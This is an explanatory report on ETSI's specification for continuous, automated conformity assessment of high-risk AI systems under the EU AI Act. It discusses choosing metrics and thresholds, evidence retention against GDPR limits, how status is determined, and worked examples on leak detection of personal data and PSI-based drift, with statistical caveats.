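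A company could use a better metric, such as the share of melanomas the app finds. It would then have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate for each extra cancer found, which patients to include in the test data, and what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each of these decisions involves a judgement about acceptable harm. For example, an app that works badly for dark-skinned patients could still score highly if the test data included few of them.

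The meaning of robustness varies even more between systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessing it requires first deciding which aspect of performance should remain stable, and under what changes. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from an AI system that catches most shoplifters. Testing against deliberate attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. The AI Act requires robustness of every high-risk system but gives no metric or threshold for any of them.

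At least accuracy and robustness produce numbers that bear directly on the requirement. Three other concerns of the Act are more difficult:

- **Human oversight.** People have to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Software can check that the stop button works and count how often staff override a recommendation. If recruiters override 2% of recommendations, the system may be very good, or the recruiters may be approving whatever it suggests. The provider could find out by giving them test cases with deliberate errors, but such a trial needs people's time and cannot run every night.
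- **Intelligibility.** The organisations that use a high-risk system have to be able to interpret its output. A program can calculate a readability score for an explanation, but an explanation can be easy to read and still give the wrong reason for a decision.
- **Effects on fundamental rights.** A company can count complaints about discrimination or loss of privacy. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, so a low number proves little. Mökander and colleagues singled out "risk to fundamental rights" as an imprecise concept.

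CABCA's compulsory quality dimensions include none of the three, which reflects this difficulty. ETSI also lists the articles of the Act that CABCA's documentation supports. The list includes those on risk management, technical documentation and accuracy, but not those on transparency towards users and human oversight.

Interviews with practitioners also cast doubt on whether people interpret requirements consistently. For *Navigating AI Conformity* (2025), a study of AI assessment tools in the journal *Electronic Markets*, researchers asked experts to imagine that they were responsible for AI at a financial company and had to assess a fraud-detection model. The experts expected requirements to differ between sectors, such as finance and healthcare, and within them, for instance between a system that pre-screens patients and one that makes the final decision on treatment. One expert, who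 had interpreted explainability and transparency for their own system, wondered, "does the auditor on the other side interpret it the same way?"

The researchers later surveyed participants in two of their focus groups. On a three-point scale, participants rated two features of a tool at 2.7 on average: letting users configure it for each case and having it evaluate the most common metrics. So these practitioners wanted shared metrics and the freedom to adapt them. The survey was small and covered only one tool, but CABCA has to solve the same problem.

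The white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that shared methods for AI are still emerging, but argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can provide stable evidence of conformity even when a model's behaviour is uncertain. That is plausible for a single system once someone has settled on the metric. ETSI's assumption is broader because it also covers turning the law into a metric, and the hiring example shows that two competent teams could do that differently. An organisation can probably find a number for almost any requirement, but for human oversight or fundamental rights, that number may be weak evidence of whether the system meets the requirement.

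### Approval, traceability and future standards

TS 104 008 partly addresses this problem in three ways. One is that stakeholders approve the operationalization specification in advance, which would give them a chance to object to the choice of metric for the hiring system. But ETSI does not specify whose approval the provider needs or what happens if the stakeholders disagree. For example, an employer might prefer equal opportunity, while a women's organisation might distrust the recruiters' judgements and insist on the disparate impact ratio.

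The people with the most at stake may not receive enough information to take part. ETSI sets out which documents each group should receive, and only the provider gets everything. Conformity assessment bodies get test protocols, results and audit logs. End users and people affected by the system get public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety. A rejected applicant could learn from a summary that the system had passed its fairness check, but not that it would have failed a different one.

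The second answer is traceability, which means every metric has to lead back to a requirement and its source. An auditor can then see who chose the metric and why, and can challenge the choice. This improves on a report that contains only a score. But both metrics in the hiring example lead back to the same requirement and the same laws, so traceability cannot show which one is right.

ETSI expects harmonised standards to fill in some of the detail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect less from the planned standard on accuracy and robustness. They argue that European standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many different uses. They predict that the standard will mainly guide procedure and leave the important choices to providers and, eventually, to the authorities that enforce the Act. Tamponi and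 colleagues think that general standards need field-specific standards beneath them, along with a shared collection of tests that providers can add to.

A detailed standard would make assessments more consistent, since every provider of hiring software could use the same metric. But a committee would then make the value judgement instead of the company. Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through articles of the Commission's proposal to identify such choices. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that committees have to stay within the law. But if the law requires only fair treatment or appropriate accuracy, several metrics may satisfy it.

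### ETSI's data-quality metrics

Some of the missing metrics have started to appear. *Navigating AI Conformity* presents a prototype that partly automates the assessment of fairness, explainability and performance. In May 2026 a different ETSI committee published a technical report with formulas for 18 measures of data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) groups them into basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. The working group also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against them.

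ETSI's report *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) tests the formulas on two public datasets. One contains 20,631 records of simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines. It scored 100% for completeness and for accuracy, which here meant that the readings were within the expected physical range. It scored 75% for traceability because the documentation met three of four requirements but was unclear about some units.

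The other dataset contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its results were more mixed:

| Metric | Result | What the test checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | The share of values present |
| Label quality | 100% | Whether 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label |
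| Coverage | 100% | Whether all five racial categories were present |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | The share of high earners among women (10.9%) divided by the share among men (30.6%) |
| Anonymity | Smallest group: 1 | How many people shared the same age, race, sex and country |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Whether sensitive fields were encrypted or masked |

In the tests, the formulas worked on real data and could reveal problems. For example, age, race, sex and country were enough to single out at least one person, a serious privacy risk that a check for missing values would not find.

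Some of the scores are less informative than they look. The label quality test checked fewer than 0.5% of the records, so its score of 100% gives almost no information about the rest. The coverage score would still be 100% if one of the racial categories contained only one person.

The representation bias score is the disparate impact ratio again, applied to incomes instead of shortlists. At 0.36 it is far below the four-fifths threshold, but the data may accurately record what women and men earned in 1994. An economist studying the pay gap would want those figures left unchanged, while a company that trained a model on them to suggest starting salaries might reproduce the gap.

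ETSI acknowledges much of this in the report, which concludes that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process" and depends on context. True accuracy was impossible to calculate for the census data because that would mean checking stated incomes against a source such as tax records. Timeliness matters for live sensor readings but hardly applies to a survey from 1994. The report recommends that ETSI turn the definitions into a technical specification and develop standard test procedures, with software to run them.

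For a provider using CABCA, the 18 metrics would help mainly with the AI Act's requirements on data. They do not measure how a finished model behaves or whether anyone oversees it properly. The census test also has no pass marks, so the provider would still have to set and justify its own thresholds.

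## The assessment cycle, from trigger to status

After the stakeholders approve the operationalization specification, software can use it to run the checks. ETSI defines an assessment cycle as one complete update of the conformity status, including the measurements, the evidence and the report. In the hiring example, suppose the company has chosen the disparate impact ratio as its metric, with a threshold of 0.80, and checks it every week and after every release.

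### What starts a cycle

Every cycle starts with a trigger, which can be planned or reactive. Planned triggers include a date and an update to the system. Reactive triggers include significant data drift, falling performance and a security anomaly. If a large employer closes on Tuesday and a very different group of people starts applying for jobs, a reactive trigger could start a cycle that day rather than at the weekly check.

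This only works if the company monitors the system for drift between cycles. ETSI's binding clauses do not describe this monitoring or set a level at which drift becomes significant. One example in the annex triggers an alert when an index of data drift rises above 0.20, but each company has to choose its own limit. The example records have a field for the frequency of planned checks but none for reactive triggers, although clause 10 requires the company to document its triggers.

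A new release has not shortlisted anyone on its first day, so the company has to test it on stored applications. ETSI describes a measurement that runs after a model goes into service, and does not require the model to pass before it reaches users. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a scheme for checking generative AI against the AI Act, places checks before release, at release and during operation.

The company can also choose how often the planned checks run. ETSI says continuous auditing typically happens in real time or close to it, but defines continuous assessment only as assessment "operating in a continuous manner". The company has to state a frequency for each requirement, but it doesn't have to justify that choice as it does its thresholds. It could check once a year and after each release. For a model that rarely changes, that would be no more often than an ordinary audit, which Fraunhofer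 FOKUS says typically takes place every six to twelve months.

The AI Act does not settle the question either. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous robots compliant, points out that Article 72 already uses the phrase "continuous compliance" for post-market monitoring, but the article sets no interval. One sensible way to choose an interval is by the number of people a fault could affect before the next check. If 2,000 people apply through the hiring software each week, a fault that appears just after a check could affect about 2,000 applicants if checks are weekly and more than 100,000 if they are yearly.

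### From measurement to follow-up

Once a trigger starts the cycle, the same four steps follow, which ETSI labels A2 to A5:

1. **Evidence gathering and measurement (A2).** Software collects the log of last week's decisions and calculates the metric. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied, the hiring system shortlisted 200 men and 150 women, so the ratio is 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75. Other metrics, such as resistance to attack, may need a full set of tests.
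2. **Analysis (A3).** Software compares 0.75 with the threshold of 0.80 and records a failure against the requirement on gender bias.
3. **Reporting and status update (A4).** The failure goes into an assessment report with a link to the evidence, and the company updates the system's status.
4. **Follow-up (A5).** The company corrects the fault, and the next cycle measures the ratio again. If the system now shortlists 170 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.85 and the requirement passes.

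*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software that does much of this. It reads the metric and threshold from a file, calculates the value and marks the requirement as satisfied or not. If the requirement fails, the software records the risk, including the affected groups, and adds a repair task to a list. The user decides in advance whether a failure is only logged, triggers a warning or stops the release. The developers tested the design on two systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

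Under ETSI TS 104 008, a failed check changes the status of the hiring system. The specification has no equivalent of stopping a release, so the system can continue to reject applicants while the company works on a correction.

The follow-up step is also weaker than it looks, because it only tests whether the ratio has recovered. The company could raise the ratio by adding unsuitable women to the shortlist. Version B in the earlier example had a perfect ratio, although suitable women still had a lower chance than suitable men. The ratio could also recover by itself if different people apply the following week. A second metric that the company did not use when designing the correction would be a better test, but ETSI does not require one.

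### The evidence

ETSI lists seven types of evidence from development and eight from operation, to use where they apply. It does not explain what each type is for. In the hiring example, they could reveal the following:

| Evidence | From development and training | From operation |
|---|---|---|
| Log files | Training runs that failed or used the wrong data | Errors, unusual access and recommendations that staff overrode |
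| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Which version the tests covered | Whether the model in service is the version that passed |
| Data samples; live inputs and outputs | Groups missing from the training data | Data drift and unequal results for women and men |
| Configuration files | Settings that differ from the plan | A changed cut-off score for the shortlist |
| Test results; performance metrics | Weaknesses present before release | Falling accuracy or slow responses |
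| Code repositories | Whether the software uses gender or a close substitute for it | Not listed |
| Hyperparameters (settings that control training) | Whether retraining followed the same recipe | Not listed |
| Security certificates and logs | Not listed | Expired certificates and attempted break-ins |
| Incident reports | Not listed | Harm that no metric covers |
| Change logs | Not listed | An update shortly before the results got worse |

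The types are most useful in combination. Live outputs may show that the ratio fell on 14 May, and the change log may show that an engineer raised the cut-off score the day before. Nobody can find discrimination by reading millions of model weights, but the weights can prove which model was running.

None of the listed evidence would show whether the people the system rejected were suitable for the job.

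The binding text on evidence also cites the wrong clauses. It requires the company to include the types of evidence listed in clauses 6.2.1 and 6.2.2, but those clauses are about self-assessment and third-party assessment. The lists are in clauses 9.2.2 and 9.2.3.

### Storage and traceability

The company has to store every metric value, comparison result and report. ETSI requires encryption, restricted access, automatic archiving and a way to search the archive. Each stored item must be traceable to its assessment cycle and to the operationalization documents that applied to it.

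This link matters when the rules change. If the company lowered its threshold to 0.75 between March and June, a ratio of 0.78 would fail in March but pass in June. With the link, an auditor can see that the software did not improve.

Traceability has to work in both directions, so that someone can follow a failed result back to the original requirement, or start with an amended article of equality law and find every metric that depends on it.

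The company chooses how long to keep its evidence, and ETSI's two examples use 180 and 365 days. The shorter period is just short of the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, since six months is at least 181 days. The Act also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

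ETSI expects the evidence from CABCA to contribute to this technical documentation. A report could therefore stay on file for years after the company has deleted the logs it was based on. Someone investigating a discrimination complaint in the third year might find a ratio of 0.85 but be unable to recalculate it.

### Personal data in the evidence

Keeping everything for 10 years would solve that problem but could break data protection law. ETSI's list of evidence includes user inputs and system outputs, which in the hiring example means CVs and decisions about named people. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may use personal data only for purposes compatible with those it was collected for. The company must also limit the data to what those purposes require, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

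The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar conflict in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server failure in 2018. It did not delete the database after the tests. Almost 18 months after Digi created it, an ethical hacker reported accessing the data of around 322,000 people. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

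In Case C-77/21, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that copying customer data to run tests and correct errors can be compatible with the original purpose (Digital Policy Alert, *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*). But the company has to erase the data once it has fulfilled the purpose (Bird & Bird, *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*).

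By the same reasoning, a provider can probably use applicants' data to check its hiring software. That a future auditor might want the CVs is a much weaker reason to keep them. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs does not override this limit, because it applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*.

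ETSI says that the retention policy should follow legal requirements, but it does not explain how to reconcile them with an audit's need for evidence. The provider has several options:

- **Keep the totals.** The company stores the number of women and men who applied and the number it shortlisted, then deletes the CVs. Nobody can later check whether the software counted correctly.
- **Replace names with codes.** This reduces the harm from a leak, but the data remains personal if someone can still link the codes to people.
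- **Keep a sample.** The company keeps a small number of cases for a short, fixed period, which allows some checking.
- **Verify before deletion.** An outside auditor repeats the measurement while the data still exists, and the company keeps the auditor's confirmation with the totals.

The last option preserves the most evidence with the least personal data, but it costs more and is impractical for daily checks. The company could use it a few times a year and keep only totals from the other cycles.

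### What each audience sees

ETSI's documentation guidelines, TR 104 119, explain how to prepare information for different readers. The writer first chooses a "documentation item", the thing to describe, such as a model or a dataset. The description consists of "information elements", such as the model's purpose, the source of its training data and its known risks. The company adapts the description to each audience's knowledge and needs, and updates it whenever the system is retrained or modified.

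The guidelines include a review of existing documentation schemes for AI. Most of them covered continuous monitoring and human oversight superficially or not at all. TS 104 008 adds the results of continuous monitoring, but its list of what each audience should receive is narrower than the guidelines in several places:

| Audience | Needs according to TR 104 119 | Receives under TS 104 008 |
|---|---|---|
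| Provider | Records of the models, data, tests, monitoring and updates | Everything |
| Auditor | System design, training data, bias tests, results for different groups and past corrections | A map of the requirements, test protocols, results and audit logs |
| Authority | Performance, data protection and corrections after failures | Conformity status, deviations in risk and a map of the legal requirements |
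| Organisation using the system | Instructions, limitations and what to do about errors or biased results | Monitoring dashboards and alerts |
| Affected person | How the system uses their data, how long it keeps the data and how to withdraw consent | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety |

The list for authorities in TS 104 008 omits corrections, so a regulator could learn that the hiring system had failed but not what the company did about it. The public summaries also omit how long the company keeps personal data, which matters because this method may involve keeping much more of it. A company can give people more information than the table requires, and the guidelines are a good reason to do so.

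### Comparison with an ordinary audit

ETSI compares CABCA with an audit under the 2018 edition of ISO 19011. ISO replaced that edition in May 2026 with *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which mainly adds guidance on remote auditing. TS 104 008 cites the 2018 edition by date, so under its rules on references, only that edition applies.

Some of ETSI's references to the 2018 edition of the ISO standard are also wrong. For example, ETSI places the collection of evidence in clause 6.4.2, which is about guides and observers. It also treats follow-up as only an implicit part of the process, although ISO has a separate clause on it.

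The stages still correspond closely. The middle column below follows ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the new edition.

| Stage | Ordinary audit | CABCA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The parties define the criteria for each audit | The company prepares a conformity specification before the first cycle |
| Planning | The audit team plans the dates, methods and samples | The company sets the metrics, thresholds and frequencies, which also configure the software |
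| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents | Software collects logs, data and other files |
| Findings | Auditors evaluate the evidence, may grade the faults and discuss them with the organisation | Software compares values with thresholds |
| Report | One report at the end, including unresolved disagreements | A report and a new status after every cycle |
| Follow-up | Somebody verifies that the organisation completed the correction and that it worked | The next cycle repeats the measurement |

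CABCA has advantages in the middle stages. Auditors usually examine a sample, which may not represent the rest, while software can check every shortlisting decision. ISO also wants auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Software that applies a fixed threshold to the same data achieves this almost perfectly.

Interviews can help an auditor interpret the numbers. If recruiters rarely override the system's recommendations, for example, one of them might explain that the team has no time to read the rejected applications.

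ISO also advises auditors to interview top managers to confirm that those managers understand the issues the audit covers. CABCA requires a named owner for each system's risks but includes no check that this person understands the risks they accept.

An auditor can also recognise when an organisation has met the wording of a requirement but missed its purpose. In its guidance, ISO warns auditors against focusing on individual clauses at the expense of the intended outcome. Where a clause is hard to compare with a written procedure, auditors should use professional judgement to decide whether the organisation has met the clause's intent. The 2018 edition of the guidance already had sections on professional judgement and interviews, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body.

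A threshold can't replace this kind of judgement. A ratio of 0.81 passes even if the system shortlists women mainly for the lowest-paid jobs. An auditor might notice the pattern while looking for something else, and ISO tells auditors to report concerns outside the scope of the audit. In CABCA, a problem without a metric can go undetected through any number of cycles. The cycle has no step for interviews, though TS 104 008 doesn't prevent a company from adding them once or twice a year and using them to revise its metrics.

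### How results determine the status

Clause 10 of TS 104 008 names three statuses: compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. ETSI does not say how many requirements, or which ones, a system has to fail before it receives a lower status. Suppose the hiring system has ten requirements and fails only the one on gender bias. Its status depends on a rule that the company has to invent:

| Possible rule | Status |
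|---|---|
| Any failure makes the system non-compliant | Non-compliant |
| A system that passes at least 90% of its requirements is partially compliant | Partially compliant |
| Failing a critical requirement makes the system non-compliant; failing a minor one makes it partially compliant | Non-compliant, if the company considers gender bias critical |

The last rule fits best with the rest of the method, because the company already has to label each requirement by how critical it is. But no clause uses these labels to determine the status. ISO also lets auditors grade faults as minor or major, but says the auditing organisation should define the criteria.

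The AI Act has no category for partial compliance. A high-risk system has to meet all the requirements that apply to it, so a customer who sees "partially compliant" needs to ask which requirement the system failed.

TS 104 008 is also inconsistent about whether a person can change the outcome. Clause 9 bases the status directly on the results, so a system that misses a threshold loses its status or receives a lower one. Under clause 6, somebody reviews the report first, and the provider does this in a self-assessment. If the provider discovers that a faulty log left out 50 of the women on the shortlist and that the true ratio was 1.00, it could record the system as compliant under clause 6, but the system would still lose its status under clause 9.

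Human review helps when the measurement is wrong, but it also lets a provider explain away a real failure. One solution, which ETSI does not require, would be to have the software lower the status immediately and let a named person restore it only with a written reason.

None of the three statuses covers a missing result. If the log file does not arrive, the software has nothing to compare with the threshold. ETSI requires the company to keep the cycle running but sets no expiry date for the status, so an old pass could remain in place. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's planned scheme for cloud services, by contrast, a company that stopped reporting would eventually lose its place in the registry.

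*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the AI Act, arguing that nothing in it establishes how long a claim of conformity holds or how much confidence it deserves. The paper proposes that such claims have a stated confidence and a period of validity. A company that checks its hiring system weekly could apply this by letting the status lapse after eight days without a new result.

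ETSI also sets no deadline for correcting a fault or reporting it. The company has to document how it escalates problems, but it could allow itself a month to respond. In an ordinary audit, ISO expects auditors to report an immediate and significant risk without delay, and the organisation usually agrees to a time frame for corrections.

*Governance-as-Code* gives an example of firmer rules for changes such as data drift. The lowest warning level triggers an automatic re-evaluation within 4 hours, and the next adds a manual review within 48 hours. A system that develops a new capability must repeat the full conformity assessment. The 4-hour and 48-hour limits are for investigating a problem, so a company would still need a separate deadline for correcting it.

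The AI Act is stricter than TS 104 008 on this point. If a provider has reason to believe that its high-risk system does not conform, the provider must take corrective action immediately. A dated report of a failed check could therefore help a regulator prove that the provider knew about a fault and waited.

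## Two worked examples: leaked personal data and data drift

TS 104 008 ends with an annex in which ETSI follows two AI systems from legal requirement to assessment report. An assistant for customer support staff passes its check, and a demand forecaster for an online shop fails. ETSI invented the companies and figures, and does not analyse the results statistically. The calculations below do so, because a score can meet a limit by chance.

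### The support-ticket assistant

In the first example, ACME Support Solutions has developed an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in the assistant's summaries or system logs, where people who shouldn't have access to them might see them.

ACME requires "No clear-text PII in answers or logs" (PII is personally identifiable information). The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, with a threshold of 0.5%. The scanner uses a machine-learning model to recognise names and searches for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. It runs weekly and after every release. The July 2025 report gives 0.3%, so the requirement passes and the system is "conformant".

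It is unclear whether ACME counts outputs and log entries together. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 summaries and replies, of which 30 contain personal data, and the software adds 9,000 routine log entries that contain none. The combined rate of 0.3% passes, even though the rate for the summaries and replies alone is 3%, six times the limit. Separate metrics for outputs and log entries would avoid this problem.

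The report also gives a single figure for the month, although the requirement calls for weekly checks. Suppose ACME scans 1,000 outputs a week and the scanner flags 1, 1, 1 and 9 of them over four weeks. The monthly rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%, but the last week's rate was 0.9% and should have failed.

### Sampling error

ACME scans only a sample of the assistant's outputs, and the report does not give the sample's size. This matters because a small sample can easily contain fewer leaks than usual. Assume for now that the scanner makes no mistakes. The upper bound in this table is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%:

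| Outputs scanned | Leaks found | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% | 0.49% |

If the true rate were 0.77%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain three or fewer leaks only about 5% of the time, so ACME can't rule out a true rate well above its limit if it finds 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs. Finding 12 in 4,000 is just enough to rule out a rate above the limit. With fewer than 598 outputs, ACME can't do so at this confidence level even if it finds no leaks.

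ETSI compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, which favours the provider when the result is uncertain. A system with a true leak rate of 0.8% would pass about one in five checks of 1,000 outputs. A stricter rule would require the upper bound to be below 0.5%, so 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs would fail and 12 in 4,000 would pass. Either rule is defensible, but a customer who reads "conformant" needs to know which one the company used.

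These bounds also assume that leaks occur independently. If one long ticket produces a summary, a reply and several log entries that all contain the same phone number, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent outputs would, and the true upper bound is higher.

### Detector error

A larger sample does not help if the scanner misses leaks. If it finds 60% of them and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 0.5% produces a measured rate of 0.3%. False alarms have the opposite effect. The same 30 detections in 10,000 outputs could mean very different things:

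| Share of leaks found | False alarms | Real leaks | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 0.22% |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Researchers have measured both kinds of error in current detectors. Recall is the share of real items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines name recognition with pattern matching, as ACME's scanner does. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested it on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio found 89% of the personal data in the tidy texts and 78% in the messy ones, which are probably closer to real support tickets. On the messy texts, it found 95% of names but only 76% of phone numbers, and about a quarter of its detections were wrong. If ACME's scanner also missed 22% of leaks,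 the upper bound on the leak rate, based on 12 detections in 4,000 outputs, would rise from 0.49% to about 0.62%.

Newer detectors make mistakes too. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested OpenAI's detector on English customer-support text and measured 84% recall and 46% precision. Presidio did worse on a combined score. The test counted a detection as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the right characters, so both detectors would probably do better at ACME's task, which only requires flagging the output.

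The choice of tool can decide whether a system passes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. If 0.6% of a system's outputs contained such a number and there were no false alarms, Presidio and Google's tool would report 0.58% and 0.56% on average, and the system would fail. Amazon's and Microsoft's tools would report 0.46% and 0.42%, and it would pass.

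All these tests include data that follows a fixed format, which is relatively easy to detect. But a customer may also write, in no fixed format, that they missed a payment because they were in hospital. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial texts in 25 languages. For highly sensitive data, such as health, religion and criminal offences, Presidio's recall was only 7%, while the large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 74% and 77%. A scanner like ACME's could therefore miss most of the leaks that would do the greatest harm.

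False alarms are also hard to eliminate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) adjusted four detectors so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. At that rate, a scanner looking for three types of data could produce ACME's entire 0.3% from false alarms.

ACME could estimate its scanner's recall by planting invented personal data in test outputs. If the scanner found 120 of 200 planted items, its recall for such items would be about 60%. Reading a random sample of real outputs would be more realistic but take much more work. In the first row of the table, the scanner missed 20 leaks among 9,970 unflagged outputs, so a reader would have to check about 500 outputs for each missed leak they found.

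### What counts as a leak

A company also has to decide what the scanner should look for. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, their own detector found 91% of driving licence numbers under one set of labels and 31% under another. The texts and the detector's output were the same, but the two sets of labels differed on how much context a string of characters needs before it counts as a licence number.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to mark what they would remove from a range of documents. Participants agreed with the researchers' labels for 89% of the information that should always be removed, but for only 48% of the information whose sensitivity depends on context.

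ACME's requirement has the same problem. A draft reply that begins "Dear Ms Novak" contains clear-text personal data and so breaks the requirement, although nobody would call it a leak when the reply is addressed to her. The scanner would need an exception for the recipient's own name, which ETSI's example lacks, but should still flag the name of another customer.

### "No" leaks and a limit of 0.5%

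The requirement allows no personal data in answers or logs, but the metric allows it in 50 of every 10,000. ETSI's reasons are that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers consider a leak rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk. Only the second reason justifies accepting real leaks. A company concerned only about false alarms could have a person check each detection and set the limit for confirmed leaks at zero. With three detections in 1,000 outputs, the checks would take a few minutes.

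Data protection law sets no permitted leak rate. Article 25 of the GDPR, which ETSI cites as a source of the requirement, requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, taking into account the risks, the cost and the state of the art. Neither a single leak nor a leak rate below 0.5% is therefore enough to determine whether a company's precautions were adequate.

The law also sets duties for individual leaks. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A phone number in a summary for the agent handling the ticket may be harmless, but one customer's medical details in a reply to another could well be a reportable breach. Each counts as one detection, and in ETSI's example neither requires follow-up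 while the overall rate stays within the limit.

### The demand forecaster

In the second example, ACME Retail Analytics checks the online shop's forecasting system for data drift every day and after every release.

The metric is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. To calculate it, software divides a variable into groups, called bins, and compares the share of records in each:

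**PSI = the sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)**

*p* is a bin's share of the training data, *q* is its share of the current data, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the shares are identical, the index is zero. Any difference raises the index, because (q − p) and ln(q ÷ p) have the same sign.

For example, suppose the shop divides its sales into four price bands that each contained 25% of the training data. Customers now buy more cheap products:

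| Price band | Training share (p) | Current share (q) | q − p | ln(q ÷ p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.228** |

The lowest and highest bands both changed by 15 percentage points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because its share fell by more than half.

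In ETSI's report for the first week of August 2025, the index is 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20. The system therefore fails the requirement, and its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". ACME has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update the way it scales its inputs.

### Where the thresholds come from

ETSI explains the threshold by a common rule of thumb: an index below 0.1 means the data is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and anything higher means major drift. ACME set its alert threshold at 0.20. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the rule to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index. The paper calls the limits arbitrary because Lewis did not link them to any particular size of change or allow for chance. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also objected that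 people use the limits without considering their error rates.

The result also depends on the bins, which ETSI's example does not specify. If the shop merged its four price bands into two, their shares would change from 50% each to 70% and 30%. The index would be 0.17 instead of 0.23, and the same sales data would pass.

An empty bin causes another problem because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The formula used by Potgieter and colleagues leaves out any bin that has no current records. If sales in the highest price band stopped and the shares became 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, the change would be bigger than the one in the table, but the index without the empty bin would be only 0.19, which passes. Other software might replace the zero with a small number, which would produce a much higher index. A company therefore needs to record how it treats empty bins along with the threshold.

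### False alarms without drift

Even if customers' behaviour has not changed, one day's sales will never match the training data exactly. Yurdakul worked out the index's statistical properties to show how large such chance differences can be. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives Yurdakul's result that, without drift, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the numbers of records in the two datasets.

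If the training dataset is very large, 1/n is close to zero, and m × PSI follows a chi-square distribution. With 50 new records, an index of 0.20 corresponds to a chi-square value of 50 × 0.20 = 10. Ten bins give nine degrees of freedom, so chance alone produces a higher value about 35% of the time.

| New records | Average PSI without drift | Chance of exceeding 0.20 without drift |
|---|---|---|
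| 50 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.045 | Less than 0.001% |

The formula is only approximate for small samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in each dataset and at least five expected records in every bin. Potgieter and colleagues simulated ten equal bins and 50 records without drift, and the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of runs. The chi-square formula predicts about 19%, so small samples may cause slightly more false alarms than the table suggests.

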